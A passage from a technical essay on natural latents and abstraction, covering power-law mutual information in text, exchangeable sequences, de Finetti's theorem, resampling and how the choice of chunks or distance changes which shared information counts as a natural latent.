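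A hierarchical grammar can produce a power law. It starts with one symbol and replaces every symbol with two in each round, so ten rounds produce 1,024 symbols. Suppose each new symbol copies its parent with the clerks' error rate, so λ = 0.8 per edge. Two symbols in the final row whose nearest common ancestor is u levels up are 2u edges apart. That ancestor has 2ᵘ descendants there, so for two symbols d positions apart, u is typically about log₂ d.

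Doubling the gap therefore adds one level, or two edges. The correlation falls by a factor of λ², and the shared information, which is proportional to the squared correlation, by a factor of λ⁴ = 0.41. A quantity that falls by the same factor at every doubling follows a power law:

I(d) ∝ d^(−α), where α = −4 log₂ λ.

For λ = 0.8, α is about 1.29. The table shows the information shared by the last symbol of a text and the symbol d places before it.

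| Gap d | Edges apart in the tree | Bits shared in the chain | Bits shared in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.531 | 0.320 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 14 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10⁻¹⁹⁴ | 0.0001 |

Both sources lose information at the same rate per edge, but two symbols a thousand positions apart are separated by a thousand edges in the chain and 20 in the tree.

### Sampling error at long gaps

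To measure such a curve in real text, researchers count how often each pair of symbols occurs at each gap and put the frequencies into the formula for mutual information. Chance makes some pairs more common than they should be, and the formula counts every such deviation as information. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, calculate the resulting error. With v possible symbols and N sampled pairs, completely independent symbols appear to share about

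(v − 1)² / (2N ln 2) bits.

The sampling error is 0.006 bits for 93 characters and a million pairs. For 10,000 equally common words and a billion pairs, it is 0.07 bits, hundreds of times the information that the tree's symbols share at a gap of 1,000. The error is about the same at every gap, so the measured curve falls and then levels off above zero, which can look like a natural abstraction.

The simplest remedy is to use fewer kinds of symbols and more data. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) used 93 characters and about a billion pairs, which put the error well below 0.0001 bits. Another remedy is to correct the entropy estimates. Mutual information is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), and small samples underestimate the joint entropy H(X, Y) most because it has the most possible outcomes. Lin and Tegmark used an estimator by Peter Grassberger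 that replaces the logarithm of each count with the digamma function. This function is slightly smaller than the logarithm, so the estimated entropy is higher.

In *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) applied these remedies, increased the sample size until the estimates stopped changing, and checked on artificial data that the method could tell exponential from power-law decay.

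### Measured decay in real text

Lin and Tegmark measured the mutual information between characters in 100 MB of Wikipedia, 114 MB of French text and 27 MB of articles from the magazine *Slate*. In all three, it fell with distance roughly as a power law. Most of the long-range information seemed to come from poems in the French sample and from markup similar to HTML in Wikipedia. Some of it therefore reflects layout rather than subject matter.

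Scheibner and colleagues had enough data to follow the curve for thousands of characters in C4, a large collection of web pages. Most of the information disappeared within 5 to 10 characters. The rest fell slowly, with an exponent of about 0.12, so doubling the gap removes only about 8% of what remains. In Wikipedia, the information was lower and dropped faster beyond about 1,000 characters.

A curve this flat suggests that document boundaries matter more than distance within a document. If some web pages are full of numbers and others have none, a digit anywhere on a page makes another digit more likely everywhere else on it, so every pair of characters on the page is equally "near".

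Scheibner and colleagues used language models to test whether a page of text is like a random draw from a fixed mix of words. A model's code length is the average number of bits needed to encode the next piece of text using the model's predictions. For such a page, code length would level off once the model had identified the mix. On C4 and Wikipedia, it was still falling after about 10,000 characters of context, though on poetry it seemed to level off. A fixed mix could explain the continued fall only if it left less than half a bit of uncertainty per character, which is implausibly little for words in random order.

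The same measurement is also evidence about Markov blankets. If the last 1,000 characters were a blanket between the next character and everything earlier, a longer context would not help a perfect predictor. It might still help an imperfect model by supplying information that a perfect predictor would already have. But three of the four models gave almost identical results on contexts longer than 1,000 characters, so the decline is less likely to come from what any one model failed to learn.

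### Distance in parse trees

Lin and Tegmark's argument explains the power law if, as tree distance increases, the information falls exponentially and the token gap grows exponentially. Nakaishi and colleagues tested both conditions on about a million sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, with a parse tree for each. They sorted words and phrases into 11 grammatical categories and measured the information between categories.

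Neither condition held. Information fell as a power law even when they measured distance in the tree. The average token gap grew only as the 0.72 power of tree distance, because English sentences branch mostly to the right. In "the dog that chased the cat that ate the fish", each clause attaches to the end of the previous one, so the tree is closer to a chain than to a balanced hierarchy. Wikipedia sentences gave similar results, as did a Japanese collection whose trees branch mostly to the left.

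A third test shows why tree distance is a poor basis for blankets. In the simple grammar, a node's category makes the words below it independent of the rest of the sentence. In the real trees, the parts of two noun phrases still depended on each other even with both categories fixed. A label such as "noun phrase" therefore omits information that matters elsewhere in the sentence. Richer labels might capture more of it, but testing them would take far more data.

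Nakaishi and colleagues studied only single sentences, so paragraphs and chapters may still form a hierarchy like Lin and Tegmark's. Text collections annotated for structure above the sentence level are too small for the same test.

### Information between passages

Measuring information between pairs of words can miss information that only whole passages contain, as in the xor example. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) constructs two families of random sequences in which the information between single variables falls with distance in the same way. In one family, the information between adjacent blocks grows as a power of their length, and in the other it grows only logarithmically.

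Researchers cannot measure the information between long passages by counting how often they occur, because almost every passage is unique. Instead, they have a language model encode the second passage with and without the first as context, and use the number of bits saved as the estimate. Each code length is an upper bound on the true entropy, but the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper or lower bound on the true information. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared the true first passage with an unrelated one as context. Both methods gave estimates that grew as a power law over thousands of tokens in Wikipedia and in books published before 1919.

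Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, extended this to documents of about 131,000 tokens, using four models on 500 books and 500 scientific documents. The information shared by adjacent passages of length C grew as C^β, with β of 0.60–0.66 for books and 0.56–0.63 for scientific documents. Adjacent passages ten times as long therefore share about four times as much information.

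They found no length at which the growth stopped or changed form. Unlike the two-well chain, the average book has no plateau, so this measurement gives no reason to define "far away" as a paragraph rather than a chapter. The result also suggests that no fixed-size summary captures everything a passage reveals about the next one. The pattern was different for computer code and formal proofs. For code, each doubling of the context helped about equally up to roughly 1,000 characters, and less after that.

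The growth also rules out the simple grammar as a full model of text, although the grammar can reproduce the slow decay between single words. In a binary tree, about log₂ C hidden symbols separate a passage of length C from everything before it. If each can take 16 values, two adjacent passages of 65,536 symbols share at most about 70 bits, and doubling their length adds at most 4 more. This limit grows only logarithmically with length, so a power law eventually exceeds it.

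Lufkin and colleagues also cut the earlier text into chunks of 24, 240 or 2,400 tokens and shuffled all but the nearest chunk. The estimated information fell, most of all with the smallest chunks. The order of distant text seems to matter, although part of the drop could come from using models trained on unshuffled text.

### Text written by language models

Lin and Tegmark trained an early neural network on Wikipedia and measured the text it wrote. Nearby characters in that text shared about as much information as in real articles, but distant ones shared much less. Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them*, found a similar limit in two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini, by comparing the vectors of words different distances apart. The result depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less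 probable tokens. At low temperatures, the models repeated themselves in loops. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, the similarity between vectors fell as a power law up to about 2,000 words and exponentially over longer distances.

Temperature alone might not cause that loss. Kühn and Rosenow generated sequences of 1,024 symbols from a known hierarchical grammar, using the grammar's exact probabilities instead of a trained model. Raising the temperature weakened the correlations and made them fall faster with distance, but the decay remained close to a power law at every temperature they tested. This suggests the exponential loss came from the small models, if a grammar with 16 symbols is a good enough model of English.

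*The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) reports that longer texts by language models were easier to compress than shorter ones, while human texts did not show this trend. A likely reason is that the models repeat words and phrases more as a text goes on.

### How the context window changes word vectors

The choice of distance also affects which words end up with similar vectors. Levy and Goldberg trained vectors on English Wikipedia with the skip-gram method, which gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. They used three definitions of a word's context: the five words on either side, the two words on either side, and the words with a direct grammatical link to it. The table shows some of each word's nearest neighbors.

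| Word | Five words either side | Two words either side | Grammatical links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogwarts | Dumbledore, Malfoy, Snape | Sunnydale, Blandings, Collinwood | Sunnydale, Collinwood, Greendale |
| Florida | Gainesville, Jacksonville, Tampa | Alabama, Gainesville, Tallahassee | Texas, Louisiana, Georgia |
| Turing | nondeterministic, computability | finite-state, primality | Pauling, Hotelling, Hamming |
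| Batman | Superman, Aquaman, Catwoman | Superman, Superboy, Batgirl | Superman, Supergirl, Catwoman |

The wide window grouped words by topic, so Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books, was near its staff and pupils. Grammatical links grouped words by function, so Hogwarts was near other fictional schools. With grammatical links, Turing was near other scientists whose names end in "-ing", possibly because the software mistook some of the names for verbs. Batman's neighbors were other superheroes under every definition.

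Levy and Goldberg then used the vectors to rank pairs of words, aiming to place pairs that are similar in kind above pairs that are merely related. Vectors based on grammatical links did best, followed by those from the narrow window and then the wide one. The order reversed when the aim was to place related pairs first. *The Role of Context Types and Dimensionality in Learning Word Embeddings* (2016) found the same pattern: the widest windows were best at capturing topical relatedness, and grammatical links were best at capturing functional similarity. Using the whole document as context is equivalent to using a very wide window, so *same document* is also a topical distance.

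A stated window size does not fully specify the distance. *Redefining Context Windows for Word Embedding Models* (2017) explains that word2vec, the software behind skip-gram, picks a random width up to the maximum for each word. With a maximum of three, a word two places away counts two-thirds of the time. GloVe, another common method, gives a word at that distance a weight of one-half. Windows also often stop at the end of a sentence, so adjacent words separated by a sentence break can fall outside each other's windows.

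Later tests of window size gave more mixed results. *Syntactic Interchangeability in Word Embedding Models* (2019) confirmed that with wider windows, a word's nearest neighbors are less likely to be grammatical substitutes for it. But on most standard tests of word similarity, widening the window hardly changed skip-gram's scores.

In small collections of text, sampling error can also look like an effect of distance. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) compared windows of 5 to 50 words with whole documents, using 363 descriptions. The two word2vec methods showed no clear trend with window size, but a method that factorizes the table of word pairs did. That table had about six million cells. Whole documents supplied about eighty million pairs, but the narrowest window supplied only a few million, so the vectors became noisier as the window shrank.

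## Exchangeable samples: shared information without any distance

Using a whole document as context treats all its words as equally near each other. Probability theory has an exact version of this idea. Random variables are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. For a coin of unknown bias, HHT, HTH and THH are equally likely, so the flips are exchangeable. They are not independent, because a run of heads suggests the coin favors heads.

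Every pair of exchangeable variables shares the same amount of information. No pair is nearer than another, so we can summarize what the variables share without defining "far away".

### De Finetti's theorem

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that an infinite sequence of yes/no variables is exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of independent, identically distributed sequences. As Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, state it, there is a unique probability distribution μ over a number p such that any sequence with h ones among its first n values has the probability

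P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ pʰ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ dμ(p).

This is the same as picking p at random from μ and then flipping a coin of bias p repeatedly. Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage later extended the theorem beyond yes/no variables. In their version, the hidden variable Θ is a probability distribution instead of one number.

Samples in an exchangeable sequence are independent given Θ even when they are neighbors, whereas chunks of a gas are independent given the temperature only when they are far apart. Θ therefore satisfies mediation, the first condition for a natural latent. The second condition, redundancy, follows from a law of large numbers. In a sequence of coin flips, the share of heads converges to p among both the odd-numbered and the even-numbered flips, so if these are the two chunks, each determines p exactly. The number of samples in a chunk thus takes the place of distance in the gas.

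The theorem does not specify μ. Orbanz and Roy (2013), in *Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures*, stress that every μ defines some exchangeable sequence, and that a learner with the wrong μ may not converge on the true Θ. For example, someone who is certain that a die is fair will remain certain however many times it is rolled. Learners will therefore agree only if none of them has ruled out the truth in advance.

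### Finite sequences

De Finetti's theorem can fail for finite sequences. Suppose an urn holds one red and one black ball, and someone draws both. The two orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. If they were a mixture of independent, identically distributed draws, there would be a hidden probability p of drawing red. Two reds never occur, so the average of p² is 0 and p must always be 0. Two blacks never occur, so the average of (1 − p)² is 0 and p must always be 1, which is a contradiction. More generally, such a mixture can't produce negative correlations between draws, while draws without replacement from an urn of n balls have a correlation of −1/(n − 1).

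The two draws still have an exact natural latent, the color of the first ball. This color can also be worked out from the second ball, and once it is known, the colors of both balls are known. De Finetti's theorem fails here because it also requires the draws to have the same distribution given the latent, which natural latents don't require.

Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, showed that the theorem is nearly true for a small part of a long sequence. Take the first k of n exchangeable variables, each with c possible values. Their total variation distance from the closest mixture is at most ck/n. If there is no limit on the number of values, it is at most k(k − 1)/2n. (The paper gives twice these figures because its distance runs from 0 to 2.)

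The proof compares two ways of drawing from an urn. Given the n values that occurred but not their order, the first k are drawn from them without replacement, while the corresponding mixture draws with replacement. If all n balls are different, the two can be told apart only when a ball is drawn twice. As in the birthday problem, the chance of a repeat is at most k(k − 1)/2n.

For 10 draws from 1,000 red and black balls, the bound is 0.02, so no event's probability differs by more than 2 percentage points. *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) restates a matching lower bound. If half the balls are red, the gap grows roughly in proportion to the fraction of the urn drawn. For 100 draws from 1,000 balls, the gap is about 0.025, well below the upper bound of 0.2.

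### Dice and coins in batches

Suppose a die is loaded in an unknown way, with every possible loading equally likely. One roll gives about 0.49 bits of information about the loading, far too little to determine it. Two batches of 500 rolls each give an estimate of the chance of a six to within about 1.7 percentage points, so the two estimates will usually be close.

Wentworth and Lorell note that any 999 of the 1,000 rolls also give nearly the same estimate, so one could treat each roll as its own chunk and require only that the loading be recoverable without any one of them. They recommend two batches instead because their error bounds grow with the number of chunks.

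The worked example is a coin with a uniformly distributed bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, and the median (whether heads or tails came up more often) is nearly redundant, with an error of 0.058 bits. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A batch measures the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only when the bias is between 0.47 and 0.53. This happens with probability 0.06, and the uncertainty is then at most about one bit.

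Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that a latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy, because the mediator accounts for all the information the chunks share. If the conditions hold only approximately, the remaining uncertainty about the redundant latent is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. For the coin, this bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Someone who knows the exact bias has about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the median, which is well within the bound.

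Neither variable is a good natural latent in the strict sense. The median holds at most one bit, while the batches share nearly four bits, so the batches are still dependent given the median. The bias has infinitely many decimal places, and no batch determines them all. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* uses a weaker form of redundancy, in which any one chunk gives about as much information about the latent as all the chunks together. The table applies this weaker condition to the bias.

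| Flips in each batch | Bits about the bias from one batch | Bits the other batch adds | Bits the batches share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.4 | 0.5 | 8.9 |

Doubling the data always sharpens the estimate by a factor of √2, which adds half a bit of information. Larger batches therefore never remove the error, though it becomes a smaller fraction of the information the batches share. If the latent has only a few possible values, the error shrinks quickly toward zero. For example, if the coin is known to land heads either 40% or 60% of the time, 10 flips leave 0.75 bits of uncertainty about which it is, 100 flips leave about 0.08, and 500 leave less than 0.0001.

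### Information that survives resampling

Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* defines abstraction without choosing chunks, using only a list of variables and their joint distribution. A resampler like the one in the Lightcone Theorem redraws one randomly chosen variable at a time, given all the others, for many steps. The abstract information is the information about the initial values that remains in the final ones.

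Wentworth's example is a collection of human genomes. If one genome is missing, it can be redrawn at random based on the others. The redrawn genome will match them at the many places where they all agree. Where 10% of them have a mutation, it will have that mutation about 10% of the time. Redrawing keeps the sequence that people share but loses the details specific to any one person.

For an infinite exchangeable sequence, the information that survives resampling is Θ. The other samples determine Θ, so every redrawn value comes from the same Θ, however many values the process replaces. In this case, Wentworth's redundant information is de Finetti's hidden variable.

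With finitely many variables, the surviving information is eventually lost too. For 1,000 flips of the coin with uniform bias, ten sweeps (10,000 redraws) replace nearly every flip, but if about half were heads at the start, the share of heads typically moves by only about 7 percentage points. Dependence on the initial share decays with a relaxation time of n(n + 1)/2 redraws, or about 500 sweeps. The share of heads is thus a good abstraction between these two timescales, as the starting well is in the two-well chain. Wentworth acknowledges that the answer depends on which limit comes first, infinitely many variables or infinitely many redraws, and leaves this to be worked out.

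One objection to the definition is that, if applied exactly, it assigns no shared information to many systems whose parts obviously have something in common. Suppose two Gaussian variables have a correlation of 0.9 and both start 2 standard deviations above average. Each redraw multiplies the expected value by 0.9, so it is about 0.24 after 20 redraws and 0.01 after 50. The values don't settle at the mean, because each redraw adds fresh noise, but they no longer carry any information about the start. The coin and its unreliable paper record behave the same way, because redrawing the two in turn is equivalent to adding more clerks to the line.

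When some information survives under Wentworth's definition, variables separated by many blankets are independent given that information, whichever sequence of blankets one chooses. This is an advantage over the Telephone Theorem, but neither guarantees that the surviving information is small.

### Repairing the approximate theory

The theory needs results that tolerate small errors, because almost nothing satisfies its conditions exactly. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell tried to show that any latent satisfying the weak form of redundancy could be replaced by one satisfying the strict form. The proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, relied on another result, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. That result concerned redrawing the latent using only the first chunk, so that once the first chunk is known, the second adds no information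 about the new latent. The claim was that the error with the two chunks' roles swapped would grow at most ninefold.

The proof first shrank all the errors by making the latent uninformative most of the time, and then used an approximation that holds when the probabilities being compared are nearly equal. Shrinking doesn't make them nearly equal, because probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 become, say, 0.002 and 0.001, and one is still twice the other. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood discovered the mistake when they found an example where the error grew more than tenfold. Further work produced examples where it grows without limit.

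All these errors used relative entropy, the average number of extra bits needed to describe data with the wrong distribution. The average is taken under the correct distribution, so events that are rare there add little to it, but redrawing the latent can make those events common. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) replaces relative entropy with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two distributions with their average. Its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so errors from successive steps can be added up. After one redraw, each of the three errors (one for mediation and two for redundancy) is at most five times their original sum.

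The new measure only partly fixes the problem, because it never exceeds one bit and so can't distinguish a large error from an enormous one. Commenters also defended relative entropy because it measures how much worse a mind would predict with the wrong model, and the theory is about which models minds will prefer.

In August 2026, Lorell published a proof of the original goal in relative entropy, written with the help of AI models and checked by the proof assistant Lean. The proof doesn't depend on the failed result. It shows that if some latent between two chunks satisfies the weak conditions with a given total error, another satisfies the strict ones with at most 1,771 times that error. Contributors soon reduced the factor to 96, and it cannot be below about 1.95. With a factor of 96, a weak latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees only a strict latent with an error of at most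 0.96 bits. So the theory is sound in principle, but the guarantee is still too weak for most practical cases.

### Exchangeable networks

A random network is exchangeable if relabeling its nodes leaves its probability unchanged. David Aldous and Douglas Hoover found the counterpart of de Finetti's theorem for such networks around 1980. In the version given in *A unified view of generative models for networks* (2014), each node i is assigned a random number Uᵢ, uniform between 0 and 1, and each pair of nodes is then connected independently with probability W(Uᵢ, Uⱼ), where W is a function called a graphon. The stochastic block model with fixed edge probabilities is a special case in which W is constant for each pair of groups.

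The function W, which may itself be random, takes the place of Θ. We can take the two chunks to be the networks among two separate sets of people, which requires no hop distance. The chunks are independent given W, and if they are large enough, we can recover W from either one, up to a relabeling of the positions.

An infinite exchangeable network is either dense or empty. If p is the average of W, a node among n others has about pn edges on average. A network of 1,000 people with 10 friends each has p = 0.01, and the same W would give a million people 10,000 friends each. In real friendship networks, the number of friends per person doesn't increase nearly this much as the network grows. If p is 0, there are no edges. *Sparse graphs using exchangeable random measures* (2014) concludes that a model can't have both exchangeable nodes and a sparse network. The block models used to detect communities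 stay sparse by dividing the edge probabilities by the number of nodes, but a small network is then no longer a random sample of a larger one.

Finite exchangeable networks are less restricted than infinite ones. Randomly shuffling the labels of a 1,000 by 1,000 grid of nodes makes it exchangeable, even though it is sparse and has an obvious geometry. But a random sample of 1,000 of its nodes contains only about two edges, so it is almost an empty network. *Sharp Total Variation Bounds for Finitely Exchangeable Arrays* (2014) extends the comparison of drawing with and without replacement to networks, and bounds how far finite cases like this can be from infinite ones. The sample's closeness to an empty network does not help describe the grid, because sampling nodes at random discards the local structure one would want to summarize.

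Changing which units are exchangeable can restore sparsity. *Edge-exchangeable graphs and sparsity* (2016) makes the edges exchangeable instead of the nodes. In a log of phone calls, for example, each call is a sample, and the order of the calls does not matter. New people can keep appearing as the log grows, so the network can stay sparse. The shared latent describes which pairs tend to call each other.

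Another approach puts the nodes on a line and requires that swapping stretches of equal length leave the network's probability distribution unchanged. Rinke and Weber (2026), in *Boundedly exchangeable graphs*, studied a class of networks whose nodes are scattered at random through an infinite space. They proved that these networks are exchangeable in this sense only if the chance of an edge is essentially the same for every pair of nodes, which excludes any rule by which nearby nodes connect more often.

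Their alternative keeps exchangeability only within bounded regions. If people are scattered over an endless plain and befriend everyone within a kilometer, the residents of one town can be treated as samples from a local graphon, while the network as a whole stays sparse. The geometry affects clustering as well as the number of friends. When Rinke and Weber matched the degree distributions of networks in ordinary and hyperbolic space, the hyperbolic networks had less clustering. Local exchangeability fits real networks better, but it needs a distance to define the regions.

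### Choosing the units

According to Orbanz and Roy, the first step in any such model is to choose the units, meaning the parts of the data that may be shuffled. In a table of film ratings, one can reasonably shuffle the viewers and the films, but shuffling individual ratings would lose track of who rated what.

The same choice is implicit in Wentworth's definition. Resampling a collection of pencils preserves the fact that pencils have a graphite core inside wood, but as one commenter pointed out, someone must first decide which parts of the world count as pencils. The resampling also uses an observer's own probabilities, so observers with different probabilities could retain different information.

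Exchangeability can fail when samples come in groups. Suppose a factory makes loaded dice, each slightly different, and someone rolls 20 of them 50 times each, one die after another. Rolls of the same die have more in common than rolls of different dice, so the 1,000 rolls are not exchangeable. If the chunks are the first and last 500 rolls, they contain different dice and share only what is typical of the factory. If the chunks are the odd and even rolls, both contain every die, and the latent includes all 20 loadings. The dice are exchangeable with each other, and so are the rolls of any one die, so a two-level model would fit.

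Ordering can also break exchangeability. In the line of clerks, neighboring sheets share far more information than distant ones, so their order matters. A weaker assumption may still hold, that the probability of a sequence depends only on its first value and on how often each value follows each other value. Under mild conditions, the sequence is then a mixture of Markov chains. HHHTTT and HTHTHT have equal numbers of heads, but they need not be equally likely. The latent is now the table of transition probabilities, and elapsed time matters again.

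Drift can be hard to notice. Suppose a die wears down over 1,000 rolls, so that the chance of a six rises steadily from 16.7% to 25%. About 18.8% of the first 500 rolls will be sixes, and about 22.9% of the last 500. The gap is only about 1.6 times its sampling error, so an analyst might dismiss it as chance. The odd-numbered and even-numbered rolls would agree more closely, because both sets contain the same mix of early and late rolls, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the die's loading was stable.

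If the analyst knows how the odds of each outcome change from one sample to the next, a weighted form of exchangeability can correct for the change. *Finite and infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* (2023) discusses a condition under which such a sequence still has a hidden variable like de Finetti's. Roughly, the weights must not become too lopsided too quickly. Mathematicians have proved the condition necessary only for yes/no variables. For the worn die, the analyst would need to measure the wear separately to get the weights.

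## When two distances give two different abstractions

The factory's dice had a larger latent when the chunks were the odd and even rolls than when they were the first and last 500 rolls. The choice of distance can change the latent in the same way, because it determines which chunks count as far apart. We saw this earlier with the rows and columns of clerks, and with the word "Hogwarts", whose neighbors changed with the definition of context. But a theorem by Wentworth and Lorell shows that any given chunks have at most one natural latent.

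### Why given chunks have only one natural latent

If a latent Λ makes two chunks, X₁ and X₂, independent, it determines any variable Λ′ computable from either chunk alone. This is the theorem that linked the coin's bias to the median.

The proof takes any one value of Λ and holds it fixed. The chunks are then independent, so the value of Λ′ computed from X₁ is independent of the value computed from X₂. Let p be the probability that Λ′ has some particular value v. By independence, both calculations give v with probability p × p. But the two calculations always agree, so this probability is also p. Only 0 and 1 satisfy p = p², so Λ′ has a single possible value for each value of Λ. (If Λ′ is continuous, the same argument applies to each range of values.)

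If Λ and Λ′ are both natural latents over the same chunks, each determines the other. They contain the same information under different labels, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. For a gas whose temperature, pressure and number density can all vary, any two of the three determine the third, so all three possible pairs are the same natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions, and Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of whatever mediator Bob uses. Bob could use all of X₁ as his mediator, since nothing in X₁ remains uncertain once he knows it, or all of X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each chunk alone, which is the redundancy condition.

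The guarantee requires Alice and Bob to use the same chunks and assign them the same probabilities. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that nearly equal probabilities are not enough. Suppose a line carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the line is broken and the output is unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. About 50 bits of evidence would change either one's mind, very little compared with the million bits on the line. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole message and Bob's is empty, and both satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

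Alice and Bob would settle this disagreement if they could watch the line. If its condition doesn't change, one transmission is enough, because a broken line would almost never reproduce a million bits by chance. A disagreement about chunks is more persistent, because they could agree on every probability and still have different latents.

### One table of readings under two distances

Suppose 200 thermometers around a city each take a reading on 200 days. Each reading is the sum of the thermometer's own constant error, the day's weather and a little noise:

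R(s, d) = A(s) + B(d) + noise.

The errors A and the weather effects B are all independent, with variance 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If we measure distance in days, we compare separate stretches of one thermometer's log. If we measure distance between thermometers, we compare separate groups of thermometers on one day.

| First chunk | Second chunk | What they share | Bits shared |
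|---|---|---|---|
| thermometer 1, days 1–100 | thermometer 1, days 101–200 | the error of thermometer 1 | 2.8 |
| thermometers 1–100, day 1 | thermometers 101–200, day 1 | the weather on day 1 | 2.8 |
| thermometer 1, days 1–100 | thermometer 2, days 101–200 | nothing | 0 |
| thermometer 1, days 1–100 | thermometer 2, days 1–100 | changes in the weather between days | 280 |

In the first row, the average of each chunk is A(1) plus the average of 100 weather effects, and that second average has a variance of 0.01. The two chunk averages therefore have a correlation of about 0.99. The correlation is the same in the second row, with thermometers and days swapped. Each latent is natural in the same weaker sense as the coin's bias, since it can be estimated from one chunk to within about 0.1. But A(1) and B(1) are independent, so the two distances give unrelated abstractions.

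In the last row, both thermometers record the same 100 days. Each thermometer's constant error cancels when we subtract one day's reading from another's, so the chunks share 99 independent differences in the weather.

A learner who models both effects can translate between these abstractions. Given the 200 errors and 200 weather effects, only independent noise remains, so these 400 numbers mediate between any non-overlapping chunks. By the theorem, they determine the natural latent under either distance, at least approximately. A learner who models only the thermometers' errors can't work out the weather from them.

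Physical objects can also have different latents under different separations. *Natural latents the concepts* uses the example of a wooden chair. At any one moment, the chair's parts share a position and orientation. The chair moves over time, but snapshots of it at different times share a geometry. It is useful to treat the chair as one rigid object because it has both latents.

Latents can also overlap. Suppose two cylinders of gas at different temperatures push against each other through a movable piston. Distant chunks within one cylinder share a pressure and a temperature, but chunks in different cylinders share only the pressure. The pressure is therefore part of the latent under both comparisons, which is not true of anything in the thermometer table.

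### Merging and splitting chunks

Merging chunks into fewer, larger ones keeps a natural latent natural, as long as at least two chunks remain. If each small chunk determines Λ, so does any group of them, and if the small chunks are all independent given Λ, so are groups that don't overlap. In the approximate case, merging can't increase either the mediation error or the redundancy error.

Splitting a chunk can destroy a natural latent. In the xor example, Z is an exact natural latent when the two chunks are the merged pair (X, Y) and Z, but none exists once X and Y are separate chunks.

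Merging can also create latents, and the result depends on which chunks we merge. Take four blocks of readings, from thermometers 1 and 2 in the first and second 100 days. Thermometer 1's first block is independent of thermometer 2's second block, so any variable that every block reveals must be constant. A constant leaves the other blocks dependent, so no natural latent exists over the four. But there are three ways to merge them into two pairs:

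- Merging by period gives chunks that share the errors of the two thermometers, about 8.5 bits.
- Merging by thermometer gives chunks that share the changes in the weather over all 200 days, about 564 bits.
- Merging crosswise, so that each chunk contains one thermometer's first block and the other's second block, gives chunks that share both, about 569 bits.

This is a problem for the view that chunks only need to be large enough. A reader of *Natural Latents: The Concepts* pointed out that no single atom reveals whether it belongs to a dog, so the chunks must contain many atoms. A reply suggested looking for information that most random subsets of, say, 2% of the atoms would reveal. This rule would require no distance, but a naive version fails because a code can hide a message so that any 2% of the variables recover it and any smaller subset reveals nothing about it. Such a code needs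 enormous variables, so limiting their size might fix the rule.

### Choosing the variables

We have to choose variables before we can group them into chunks, and that choice can change the natural latent. *Natural Abstractions* gives an example with two particles on the same side of zero. If the chunks are the particles' positions, the side is a one-bit natural latent. If the chunks are their center of mass and separation, the natural latent is empty, provided the jitters are Gaussian with equal variance. Each latent is unique only for its own chunks, so the theorem doesn't determine which description to use.

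Simpler changes also affect what variables share. Listing a variable twice makes everything about it redundant, and combining two variables into one hides what they had in common. Ordinary data cleaning can have similar effects. If a technician recalibrates the thermometers, their errors disappear, and two stretches of one log no longer share anything. If an analyst instead subtracts the average of each thermometer's 200 readings, this removes the shared error but makes the averages of the two stretches exact opposites, which creates a new shared variable.

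Wentworth again replies that physical influences are local, so each chunk should be a small patch of space and time. In the discussion of *natural latents the math*, Wentworth adds that an agent isn't completely free to choose the chunks, because its own sensors and actuators are in particular places at particular times. Wentworth accepts that one can still choose the size of the patches, but expects locality to settle most of the rest. But a long series of harmless changes within small, overlapping patches can mix variables that are far apart.

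For the thermometers, locality rules out starting from combinations such as the sum of two distant readings. But it doesn't determine whether to use distance in days or in meters, because influences are local in both. Chunks that are far apart in both days and meters share nothing.

The reply is weaker for data about people, such as the friendship network. Variables such as "opinion" or "income" are summaries that a researcher has chosen, and a table of survey answers usually contains no record of what influenced what. In an ordinary neural network, the arithmetic determines which numbers affect which, but each number in one layer can affect every number in the next, so the layer has no small neighborhoods.

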